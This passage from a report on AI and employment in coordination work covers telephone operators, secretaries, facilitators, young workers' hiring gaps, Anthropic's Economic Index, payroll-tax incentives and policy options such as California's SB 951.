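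Medical scribing is also both a job and a form of training. Many American scribes are students who hope to enter medical school, and they accept modest pay partly because they can watch doctors work. A hospital that replaces them with software saves their wages, but the loss of that early experience mostly affects the students and whoever trains them later.

Firms could deliberately replace the practice that juniors lose. A junior could run the calmer part of a meeting while a senior colleague watches, or rehearse with simulated groups like those in FaciliTrain. She could also write her own summary and compare it with the software's, which might teach her more than taking minutes did. This training takes paid time that no client asked for, and firms that adopt AI to save money may be reluctant to spend the savings on it. A professional facilitator who works alone has even less reason to train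 a beginner, who could soon compete for the same clients.

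## What has happened to employment in coordination jobs

Censuses, surveys and payroll records show whom employers kept and hired, though seldom why, whereas exposure scores describe what AI could do to an occupation. The longest-running records on coordination work cover telephone operators and secretaries, who were mostly women.

### Telephone operators after the dial

In the early twentieth century, an operator at the local exchange connected each American telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were young, white, American-born women, and telephone operating was the most common job for such women under 20. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, then the country's largest employer, installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half the network, and callers began to dial for themselves.

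Cities made the change at different times. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, collected the dates from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They then used census records to compare young women in cities before and after the change with young women in similar cities that had not yet made it. They therefore had data on where automation had actually happened, whereas most studies of AI have data only on which jobs are exposed to it.

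After a city switched to dialling, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and never recovered. Yet the proportion of young women in work did not fall. Typing, secretarial and restaurant jobs grew in the same cities and absorbed women who might otherwise have become operators, at similar or slightly lower pay. Feigenbaum and Gross think that businesses found new uses for the workers who had become available, a form of Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect. Cheaper calls do not explain the growth in these jobs, because the switch to dialling had only a modest effect on prices. The reinstatement effect was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had reduced demand, and displacement seems to have dominated there.

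Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next, even when they married and changed their names. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were less likely to have a job than similar women elsewhere. Some had found other work in the telephone industry, but others, especially older ones, had left the workforce. Those who still worked were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation.

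A city's job market could therefore recover within a few years even though many of the women who lost their jobs as operators did not. An administrative assistant in her fifties has more in common with those women than with the teenagers who became typists instead of operators.

In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross point out that AT&T took nearly a century to automate its telephone operators' work, even though inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s. An AI note-taker can spread much faster because it doesn't require new exchanges. But connecting calls was nearly all of an operator's job, while few assistants do only one task.

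### Secretaries since office computing

The secretarial jobs that absorbed would-be operators have since declined too. The Associated Press' *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (2026) reports that the number of Americans working as secretaries or administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024, while the overall workforce grew. That is a fall of 40 per cent, or about 2.5 per cent a year. The figures come from a household survey that changed its occupation codes during this period, so reclassification may account for some of the fall.

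Emily Rolen, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, told the Associated Press that technologies that raise productivity had limited the demand for office workers. Word processing, speech-to-text software and scheduling tools each changed the job.

Software took over only part of this work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* explains that staff now prepare their own documents, managers do tasks that assistants used to do, and many executive assistants support more than one manager.

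Secretarial employment began falling long before language models, so further losses alone don't show that AI is responsible. An AI effect should make the decline faster. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that employment of general secretaries and assistants (excluding medical, legal and executive ones) fell by about 31,000, or 1.8 per cent, in the year to May 2025. That is no faster than the average annual rate since 2004, but the two figures come from different surveys, and May 2025 is early to see effects from many of the products now on sale.

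Medical secretaries show why exposure to AI is a poor guide to job losses. The Bureau includes both medical and general secretaries among 18 occupations it expects AI to affect. Employment in all 18 fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Excluding medical secretaries, employment in the group fell by 1.6 per cent. Software can take over much of the scheduling and paperwork in either job, but healthcare is growing quickly and needs more people to do the rest of the work.

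In national figures, jobs lost to offshoring can also look like jobs lost to AI. The Associated Press describes Stephanie Martinez, an executive assistant who works remotely from El Salvador for the webinar company Sequel.io and uses AI for note-taking and meeting preparation. Her chief executive says AI could not replace her. If an American employer replaced a local assistant with someone like Martinez, US data would show one fewer job, even though a person would still be doing the work.

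### Official counts and projections

The Bureau published new ten-year projections in August 2026. The table combines its *Occupations with the largest job declines* and *Top skills by major occupational group* with its profiles of *Project Management Specialists* and *Meeting, Convention, and Event Planners*. The event planners' figures are from an older edition.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 |
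|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.89 million | −6.0% |
| Data entry keyers | 132,000 | −25.5% |
| Word processors and typists | 40,000 | −34.4% |
| All office and administrative support | 18.8 million | −4.0% |
| Project management specialists | 1.09 million | +7% |
| Managers of all kinds | 13.7 million | +6.2% |
| Meeting, convention and event planners | 149,000 (in 2023) | +7% (by 2033) |
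| All occupations | 170.3 million | +3.5% |

The Bureau expects employment to fall most in occupations built around one task, such as typing. This fits Garicano's argument that a job is easier to automate when its tasks are easy to separate, but it is a projection, so it cannot confirm the theory.

The outlook for general assistants has worsened quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects the occupation to lose 114,100 jobs by 2035. A year earlier, it expected a loss of 30,800 over a decade, which would have left 1,913,200 jobs in 2034. Its count for 2025 is already lower than that, at 1,889,800, though revisions to the data may explain part of the difference.

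This projection is mild. A fall of 6 per cent in ten years is about 0.6 per cent a year, a third of the rate in the year to May 2025. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress becomes much faster, and says it has no data on how AI would affect productivity in different industries. It also assumes full employment in 2035, so its model could not project mass unemployment whatever the effects of AI. METR estimates that AI progress has accelerated, which is a reason to think the projected loss of assistants' jobs is too small.

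The Bureau expects employment of project managers to grow because organisations want to be more productive and because IT projects are growing in number and complexity. AI could weaken the second reason. If one engineer with AI agents can do what took a team of six, a company may run more projects but have fewer people to coordinate on each. About 22 per cent of project management specialists work in construction, where this is less of a concern.

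An occupation can shrink without anyone being dismissed. In the edition published in 2025, the Bureau expected about 358,300 openings a year for secretaries and assistants of all kinds, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. If employers left one in ten of those openings unfilled, the occupation would lose about 36,000 jobs a year, or 1 per cent of its total, and none of them would be counted as layoffs. Employers will have many chances to do this as people retire, because 34 per cent of secretaries and assistants are 55 or older, compared with 23 per cent of the whole workforce, according to the Associated Press.

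Because of the same turnover, people looking for office work will still find jobs advertised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 1.7 million openings a year in office and administrative support, even as total employment in those occupations falls by an average of 75,000 a year.

### Facilitators are missing from the official figures

Professional facilitators have no occupational code of their own. Official surveys probably count them among consultants, trainers and other occupations, so a large fall in their work could go unnoticed. Figures for event planners are a poor substitute, because planners mostly book venues, arrange catering and transport, and pay the bills. A company could hire more of them for its conferences and still let software run every discussion.

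Surveys can collect data on facilitators' fees, bookings and use of AI. But nobody has a complete list of facilitators from which to draw a random sample, and surveys distributed through professional associations or newsletters will mostly reach people who are established and still in business.

Suppose 1,000 facilitators each work 60 paid days a year, or 60,000 days in total. AI then drives 200 out of the field, and the remaining 800 pick up some of their clients and work 65 days each. A survey of those 800 would show average bookings up 8 per cent, even though total days worked had fallen 13 per cent, to 52,000. Researchers would have to follow the same people from year to year, including those who leave, to detect the fall.

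Directory prices, such as those that Alsobay and colleagues collected, show what facilitators ask for a day's work but not how many days they sell. There is no good basis yet for saying whether AI has reduced facilitators' paid work.

### The gap among young workers

The clearest change in employment since ChatGPT's release is among people at the start of their careers. The evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a payroll study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised in August 2026. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracks how many people of each age work in each group, starting in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

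They find no widespread, economy-wide displacement. The 19 per cent gap for 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations is easy to misread. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that young workers' employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The gap compares the two:

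**Gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%**

For every 100 young people who worked in highly exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, not 81. There would have been 110 if these occupations had grown as fast as less exposed ones. The gap would also widen if a graduate who could not find work as a programmer took a less exposed job instead, because that would reduce employment in the exposed group and raise it in the other. Similarly, some young women who might have become telephone operators became typists instead, and total employment did not fall.

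The gap was 15 per cent in the July 2025 data and has grown since. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has not visibly adjusted. If assistants' jobs follow the same pattern, the people affected will mostly be applicants who never get an offer, and colleagues may not notice the change.

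Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the kind of knowledge a job needs may matter. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. It has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. A new assistant who has learned the company's template for minutes has mostly codified knowledge, while a facilitator who can sense that an argument is about to start has tacit knowledge.

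Applying these figures to coordination work is an inference. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates them every month and publishes separate results for software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides, but not for assistants or project managers.

The sample may also represent assistants poorly. The gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys, and the difference is concentrated in education, healthcare and public administration. About half of American secretaries and assistants work in those three sectors, based on the Bureau's 2024 figures.

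Women are more exposed to AI than men on average. In the payroll sample, 43.8 per cent of women work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32.4 per cent of men. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations, women's employment has shrunk by 4.5 per cent a year since ChatGPT's release, and men's by 2.5 per cent. However, young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in the least exposed occupations, so AI cannot be the only reason for the difference.

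### Automating and augmenting uses

The best evidence against the Toronto economists is the August revision's contrast between occupations where AI use mostly automates tasks and those where it mostly complements workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October update supports only half of that contrast.

The Lab calculates what share of each occupation's uses of Claude automate work and what share augment it. Employment of young people is still falling or growing more slowly in occupations with a higher share of automating uses, but it has no clear relationship with the share of augmenting uses. One share doesn't determine the other, presumably because some uses fit neither class.

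The August and October findings can be reconciled, since the rise in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported for complementary uses of AI was mainly among experienced workers. Still, the October figures suggest that using AI to automate work is a warning sign for beginners, and that using it to augment work offers them no particular protection. This weakens the case for promoting augmentation as a way to create jobs for young people.

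Job advertisements give the distinction a little more support. Goldman Sachs economists quoted in the Daily Herald found that openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations highly exposed to substitution by AI. Openings had also fallen in occupations exposed to augmentation, but more gradually.

### Studies that find little effect

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises its own results and those of several other researchers who found few or no job losses from AI. Yale University's Budget Lab found little relationship between exposure to AI and changes in total US employment, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag found no effect on the labour market as a whole.

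These results do not contradict the payroll study, because a gap among young workers would barely show in the totals. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of employment in the payroll sample, and about two-thirds of workers of all ages were in the two most exposed groups. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, a 19 per cent shortfall among those in exposed jobs would amount to less than 1 per cent of total employment. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations is still growing, by 1.1 per cent a year compared with 2.0 per cent in the least exposed.

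Johnston and Makridis used US data up to 2024 and found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. This is compatible with fewer jobs for beginners. For example, a consulting firm that wins more business because AI makes its reports cheaper might hire six experienced consultants and stop recruiting juniors to take notes.

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI had caused the gap, one would expect larger changes at firms that encourage its use. But employees may use chatbots whether or not their employer encourages them, so encouragement may be a weak measure of use. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found the opposite in American résumés and job advertisements. In their data, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment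 hardly changed.

Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. A company that is cutting costs might buy AI tools and freeze graduate recruitment in the same month. Its junior jobs would then fall after adoption even if the tools had no effect on them.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

ChatGPT's effect on employment is hard to isolate because the US Federal Reserve had begun to raise interest rates eight months before its release, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Technology firms, which employ many people in exposed occupations, were particularly sensitive to higher rates. Companies that stop expanding usually need fewer beginners, regardless of the software they use.

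Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after controlling for exposure to interest rates and after excluding technology firms and computer occupations. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. Higher rates may explain part of the early decline, but they are a poor explanation for the widening in 2025 and 2026.

Many companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, as critics say Block did. They could have corrected this by recruiting fewer graduates for a few years. If that were the only cause, young workers' employment in exposed occupations should have returned to its earlier position relative to other jobs and stayed there. According to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, it was back to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and then kept falling.

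Remote work is the hardest of the three to rule out. Lambert and Schindler found that juniors' share of hiring had declined in jobs exposed to AI, but that exposure to remote work could explain the pattern. Beginners may be harder to train when their colleagues are at home, so a remote firm has a reason to prefer experienced people. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely those that AI can help with, because remote work and AI both depend on tasks done on a computer. An assistant who schedules online meetings, for example, is exposed to both.

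The two studies disagree, because the gap in the payroll data persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work. The two kinds of exposure overlap so much that the answer can depend on how researchers measure each one. After improvements to the payroll data, estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring still pointed in the same direction but were more sensitive to these measurement choices.

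When Brynjolfsson and colleagues include their broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024. The Lab thinks other factors probably caused the earlier declines. That seems right, because few companies could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months of its release. The gap shrinks with controls for education, so some of it may also reflect a weaker market for graduates in general.

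Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities with and without dial telephones. ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, so researchers have to compare occupations instead, and these differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations since 2024, but it is unknown how much of the 19 per cent it accounts for.

### The forecast for middle managers

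In October 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by the end of 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structures, eliminating more than half of their middle management positions. If those organisations employed a fifth of all middle managers, more than a tenth of middle management jobs would disappear in about two years.

With less than a month of 2026 left, the employment data show nothing like a cut of that size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 13.7 million managers in 2025 and expects the number to grow. It also expects 5 per cent more top executives by 2035, a group that includes general and operations managers. Payroll records up to June 2026 show no gap among experienced workers in exposed occupations, and most middle managers are experienced.

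This evidence is indirect because the official category of managers includes everyone from chief executives to farmers, and no statistic counts middle managers separately. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, the number of managers fell slightly, from 20.9 million in 2023 to 20.7 million in 2024, but most of that period came before the forecast. The survey's total is much higher than 13.7 million, partly because it relies on how people describe their own jobs.

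Headcounts could also fail to show a real change in managers' work. If a company removes a layer of management and turns those managers into player-coaches, as Dorsey and Botha recommend, they may keep their salaries and even their job titles. A few large companies have flattened their structures as Gartner expected, and Block's cuts went further than most. But a loss of one in ten middle managers would probably show up in national data, even in a category this broad, and so far it has not.

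## Who chooses between augmentation and replacement, and whether policy can change the choice

Brynjolfsson thinks that society can choose how AI affects workers, as do Acemoglu and his colleagues. In an office, several groups share that choice. Developers decide what a product does by default, employers decide which posts to fill, and users decide how much of a task to hand over. Assistants and facilitators, whose income depends on these decisions, often have no part in them.

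### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people divide work with its model Claude. It sorts conversations into five types and groups them as automation or augmentation:

| Type | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user hands over a task and sends back short requests, such as making an email more casual | Automation |
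| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine a piece of work together | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

Conversations in the chat product are split nearly evenly between augmentation and automation. Anthropic (2026) classed 56 per cent as augmentation and 41 per cent as automation in January 2025. Automation was slightly ahead by August, but augmentation led again in November, by 52 per cent to 45. Augmentation's share reached 53 per cent in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

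Businesses that build Claude into their own software through its programming interface mostly use it to automate tasks. Anthropic (2025) found automation patterns in 77 per cent of this use. Office and administrative tasks made up 13 per cent of it in November 2025, up three percentage points from August. Anthropic thinks these include managing email, processing documents and scheduling, so businesses are using Claude for more of an administrative assistant's typical tasks in the setting where people are least involved.

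Anthropic (2026) reports that automation through the programming interface then fell sharply by February 2026. PPC Land attributes the fall to how Anthropic classifies workflows. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, splits one piece of work into many small requests, and the index counts each separately, so the fall may not mean that businesses involve people more.

The newest edition of the index, covering spring 2026, suggests that a product's design affects how much people delegate. Anthropic rated Claude's freedom to make decisions on a five-point scale, and the rating was higher in Claude Code than in the chat products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The gap in autonomy persisted when both products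 used the same model. People who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate, but the difference is some evidence that developers have a real choice.

### From conversations to jobs

A conversation that Anthropic classes as augmentation may still eliminate a job. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, Neely (2026) reports that one company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. If an executive refines a query with Claude over several rounds, Anthropic's index would count that as augmentation, but its data would not show that the company didn't hire an analyst.

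Conversely, if a manager tells Claude to summarise a meeting that nobody used to take minutes for, the conversation counts as automation but replaces nobody's work.

The index also counts conversations and requests, not hours or wages. A program that files 1,000 emails can generate 1,000 records, while a manager who spends an afternoon on a reorganisation plan generates one. In February 2026, 42 per cent of chat conversations were personal and 12 per cent were coursework, so at most 46 per cent were for work. A change of one or two points in the overall split could come from student holidays.

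Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. Those who automated most were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay and job security. About 10 per cent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 per cent. Managers made up 23 per cent of the sample and women only 12 per cent. Most secretaries and assistants are women, so the survey is a poor guide to what they expect.

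### Who gets the time that AI saves

Two-thirds of the companies in Anthropic's interviews said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Neely reports that most of the hiring reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. These companies are Anthropic's own customers, so they may not be typical, but the pattern matches the payroll data on young workers.

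Employers also receive most of the gains. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, reports that 55 per cent of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19 per cent cut its costs. Only 7 per cent directly benefited employees, and 1 per cent gave them more rest.

Some workers keep the gains from AI to themselves. An executive at one company found that staff would not admit AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. If the company promised to let them keep half of that time, it might gain the other five hours a week per person. Staff have little reason to trust such a promise if the company can withdraw it the following year.

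### Why companies might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues think the market, left alone, produces too little AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. One reason is that managers can profit from replacing well-paid workers even when the replacement is wasteful, as with the $100,000 coordinator and the $75,000 software. Another is that managers in conflict with a union may want to depend less on its members, and a tool that made those members more productive could increase that dependence. The union reason probably applies more to factories than to meetings, since few private offices in the United States have a union.

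Developers, in turn, build what they expect employers to buy. The leading AI companies have become good at making and marketing automation software for businesses, so more automation software is their easiest next product. Start-ups follow them because they hope to sell their technology to a large company or be bought by one. Acemoglu and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions make some later ones easier and more attractive. Workers can add to the problem by refusing to learn a tool that demands new skills.

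The last cause they describe is an ideology. Many AI researchers want above all to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A laboratory that measures success this way will naturally focus on doing people's work without them. A firm that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to spend those years on tools for its staff. Acemoglu and colleagues doubted in February 2026 that AGI was close, but METR's later evidence that AI progress has accelerated makes it riskier to base a long-term programme on that doubt.

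Acemoglu and colleagues accept that pro-worker tools might be technically harder to make or less profitable, in which case subsidies could waste money. Meeting software companies also have mixed incentives. Office software companies commonly charge per user, so a customer that lays off ten assistants also cancels ten subscriptions. This gives the seller some reason to want its customers to keep their staff, though less if it can charge more for an AI that does the staff's work.

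### Nine policy directions

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine ways for governments to encourage pro-worker AI. The right-hand column applies them to coordination work:

| Direction | What governments would do | Likely effect on coordination work |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to favour tools that support staff | Possibly large, since about half of US secretaries and assistants work in these sectors or in public administration |
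| Expertise in government | Hire people who can set goals for AI and judge the results | Indirect, through better purchasing |
| Research grants | Fund work on how people and AI can collaborate well | Could pay for trials of professional facilitators with AI |
| Competitions | Offer prizes instead of buying to a fixed specification | Could reward tools that improve a facilitator's results |
| Tax | Tax labour, equipment and software more equally | Direct but small |
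| Antitrust | Examine mergers and predatory pricing more strictly | Could help small companies compete with Microsoft, Google and Zoom |
| Worker voice | Give workers a say in how employers use AI | Direct |
| Rights over expertise | Give people more control when AI learns from their work | Direct, but hard to enforce |
| Licensing | Relax rules that reserve work for established professionals | Little, since facilitators and assistants need no licence |

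Public purchasing is the most practical of these. Government insurance programmes pay for 43 per cent of American health care, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. A hospital system could test two scheduling tools and buy the one that lets its secretaries solve more problems for patients, without first defining pro-worker AI. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money to adopt electronic records and penalised those that did not, the share that had them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. That shows how quickly a government can spread a technology, but it is harder to predict what the technology will do to jobs.

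### Payroll tax and software

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the US tax code taxes hiring people much more heavily than buying software to automate their work. Suppose a profitable company pays an assistant $50,000 a year and could replace her with a software subscription that does equally good work for $53,000. At 2026 federal rates, the employer also pays 7.65 per cent payroll tax on her salary (6.2 per cent for Social Security and 1.45 per cent for Medicare). This adds $3,825, which makes employing her more expensive than buying the software. The example ignores state taxes, unemployment insurance, health benefits and the cost of switching.

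| | Assistant | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or subscription | $50,000 | $53,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $3,825 | $0 |
| Cost before corporate tax | $53,825 | $53,000 |
| Cost after deduction at 21% | $42,522 | $41,870 |

Without payroll tax, the assistant would cost $3,000 less than the software, but the tax makes her $825 more expensive before corporate tax deductions. The company therefore replaces her, even though the software uses more resources. The company can deduct either cost from its taxable profit, which narrows the gap but doesn't change which option is cheaper.

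Buying software outright gives a similar result. Companies can generally deduct the full cost immediately, under a rule that a 2025 law made permanent. If a program costs $100 and brings in $110 a year later, the deduction reduces its cost to $79 and tax reduces the income to $86.90. The return is still 10 per cent, so corporate tax does not discourage the purchase, but there is no such offset for the payroll tax on wages.

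Equal treatment could mean lowering payroll tax or imposing a similar tax on software. Lowering payroll tax would leave less money for Social Security and Medicare. Employers might also pass on part of the cut as higher pay, which would benefit assistants but not make them cheaper to employ. A tax on all business software would apply to a facilitator's report-writing tool as well as an AI host.

In this example, payroll tax changes the decision only if the software costs between $50,000 and $53,825. So-so technologies, which displace workers but save little, fall in that range, so the reform targets the right problem. But most scheduling and note-taking software costs a small fraction of a salary. If $2,000 of software can do the work, a company will buy it whether payroll tax is 7.65 per cent or zero.

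### Who owns what a worker knows

Companies increasingly train AI on recordings of their own staff at work. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "expertise theft" when the workers have no control and receive no payment, and want laws that give people more ownership of their skills and creative work. For instance, a company that records every project meeting to get automatic minutes also collects thousands of examples of how its best project managers handle a missed deadline, which it could use to train AI to replace them.

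A freelance facilitator can at least add a contract clause that forbids the client to use recordings to train AI, but one person has little bargaining power. If a developer needs recordings of 100 workshops and each of 5,000 facilitators could supply ten, the developer needs only ten facilitators. Anyone who asks for a high price can expect somebody else to accept a low one, even if the finished product later takes some work away from all 5,000. To gain bargaining power, facilitators would have to negotiate together, much as songwriters license their music through collecting societies.

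Even collective rights might not be enough if developers don't need professionals' recordings. The self-taught facilitator in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* suggests they may not need them.

Two of the nine directions also conflict somewhat, because rights over expertise protect established experts, while looser licensing lets less experienced people compete with them. If London's taxi drivers had owned the knowledge of the city's streets, they could have kept out the newcomers who gained from navigation apps. A right to payment would avoid much of this problem, because experts would share in the income but couldn't block the tool.

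### Worker voice and notice of job cuts

Acemoglu and colleagues think workers as a group have no meaningful say in how companies develop and use AI. They want unions and other organisations to press for protective rules, including limits on intrusive monitoring. Such rules affect power at work even when nobody's job is at risk. Office staff, for example, might negotiate over whether managers may see how long each person spoke in a meeting, or whether the company may use meeting transcripts in appraisals.

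California adopted several rules of this kind on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that one bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Another restricts surveillance that uses AI to infer emotions, which might affect meeting software marketed as detecting whether people are bored or angry. Unions sponsored the first law, so workers had some influence through politics even where they have little at their own company.

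The unions also sponsored SB 951, which deals directly with job losses. California already required employers with 75 or more employees to give 60 days' notice before laying off at least 50 people, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm. An early version of the bill would have required 90 days' notice of job losses caused by AI and banned employers from discharging the affected workers during that time, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026).

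Legislators gradually weakened the bill. By May the notice period was back to 60 days, but employers would still have had to tell the state when AI was the sole reason they stopped hiring, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951* (2026). The final law covers mass layoffs, relocations and closures. If AI wholly or substantially causes the job losses, the employer must include information about this in the notice it already has to give. The size thresholds, notice period and penalties stay the same, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed even this version because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

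SB 951 takes effect in July 2027, so it has not yet changed anything. New York has had a similar rule since 2025, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer's layoff notice cited AI in the first year. Connecticut's version took effect in October 2026. All three require disclosure but let employers choose between augmentation and replacement.

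New York's record contrasts with what companies announce publicly. US employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 per cent of all cuts, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. That count is national, so it is not directly comparable with New York's. But some companies may be more willing to mention AI to investors than to a labour department. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb blames unclear guidance about what counts as AI-related and whether employers have to answer.

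Better guidance would help with large layoffs. Under SB 951, a Californian company that told investors it was cutting thousands of jobs because of AI would have to give its staff and the state the same reason, or risk having the inconsistency noticed. California will also publish a quarterly summary of the job losses, which researchers could find useful.

None of this helps much with coordination jobs. A company that leaves three assistants' posts empty as people retire is far below the threshold of 50, and it has not laid anyone off. The hiring notice that California dropped came closer to addressing this, but few employers would admit that they had stopped recruiting only because of AI. A bill in the US Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make companies report AI-related layoffs to the federal government. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors in the House, says it would also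 provide data on changes in hiring, which would be more useful for coordination jobs.

### Objections to steering

A government that wants to subsidise augmentation has to identify it, which is hard because the same meeting software can augment a manager while automating an assistant's work. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that human-complementary work is hard to target in the abstract. If the subsidy covered any tool with a human in charge, the maker of an AI meeting host could qualify by adding a button that lets somebody approve the agenda.

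Some policies avoid the problem because they don't depend on how a tool is labelled. Lower payroll taxes make people cheaper to employ whatever software they use, and antitrust law and limits on surveillance apply to both kinds of tool. A public hospital that buys software for its own staff can also monitor how their work changes and switch suppliers. The objection is therefore a good one against a general subsidy for "pro-worker AI", but it doesn't apply to most of the nine directions.

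Another objection is that a company which holds back will lose to one that automates. If two consulting firms offer the same workshop, and one replaces its junior staff with AI and cuts its price by a third, the other may have to follow. A rule that applies to both firms removes this pressure between them, but not the pressure from competitors abroad. Remote assistants already work across borders, so a tax that raised the cost of automating in one country could push some of the work to another. Hospitals, schools and facilitators who work in person face much less foreign competition, so purchasing and training policies are more likely to last in those settings than in online administrative work.

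Economists often prefer to let firms automate and then compensate the people who lose. Whether this is cheaper than steering depends on three amounts. G is the yearly gain to the firm and its customers, L is the worker's yearly loss, and k is the extra cost of raising and delivering each dollar of compensation. There is enough money to compensate the worker fully if:

**G > (1 + k) × L**

Suppose software saves a company $20,000 a year after paying for itself, and a coordinator who has to take another job loses $12,000 a year. If k is 0.3, full compensation costs $15,600 ($12,000 × 1.3) and leaves $4,400 for everyone else. Blocking the software would give up $20,000 to save the coordinator $12,000. If the software saved only $14,000, that wouldn't cover the compensation, and steering the company towards a different tool would make more sense. Compensation is therefore best when automation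 saves a lot relative to the worker's loss, and steering is best when it saves little, provided that a government can tell which is the case before companies buy the software.

The calculation also assumes that somebody will pay, which Brynjolfsson doubts because of what happened after free trade. And it leaves out bargaining power and the value people place on their work. A payment would satisfy only some of the hopes Claude users described when Anthropic asked them what an economy shaped by AI should look like in ten years. More than half described some form of meaningful work alongside AI, just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs, and about a third wanted the gains to be widely shared.

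Compensation is also harder when companies cut jobs by hiring fewer people. After American cities switched to dial telephones, a government could have found the operators who lost their jobs and sent them money. It can't do that for a graduate who would have become an assistant if AI had not existed, because neither the graduate nor the employer knows which applicant would have got the job.

A subsidy for hiring beginners would reach some of these people without requiring anyone to classify software or prove what caused a job loss. It could also pay for some of the training that juniors used to get by taking minutes. But employers would also collect it for people they were going to hire anyway. If $5,000 per beginner persuaded a firm to hire ten instead of eight, the government would spend $50,000 to create two jobs, or $25,000 per job.
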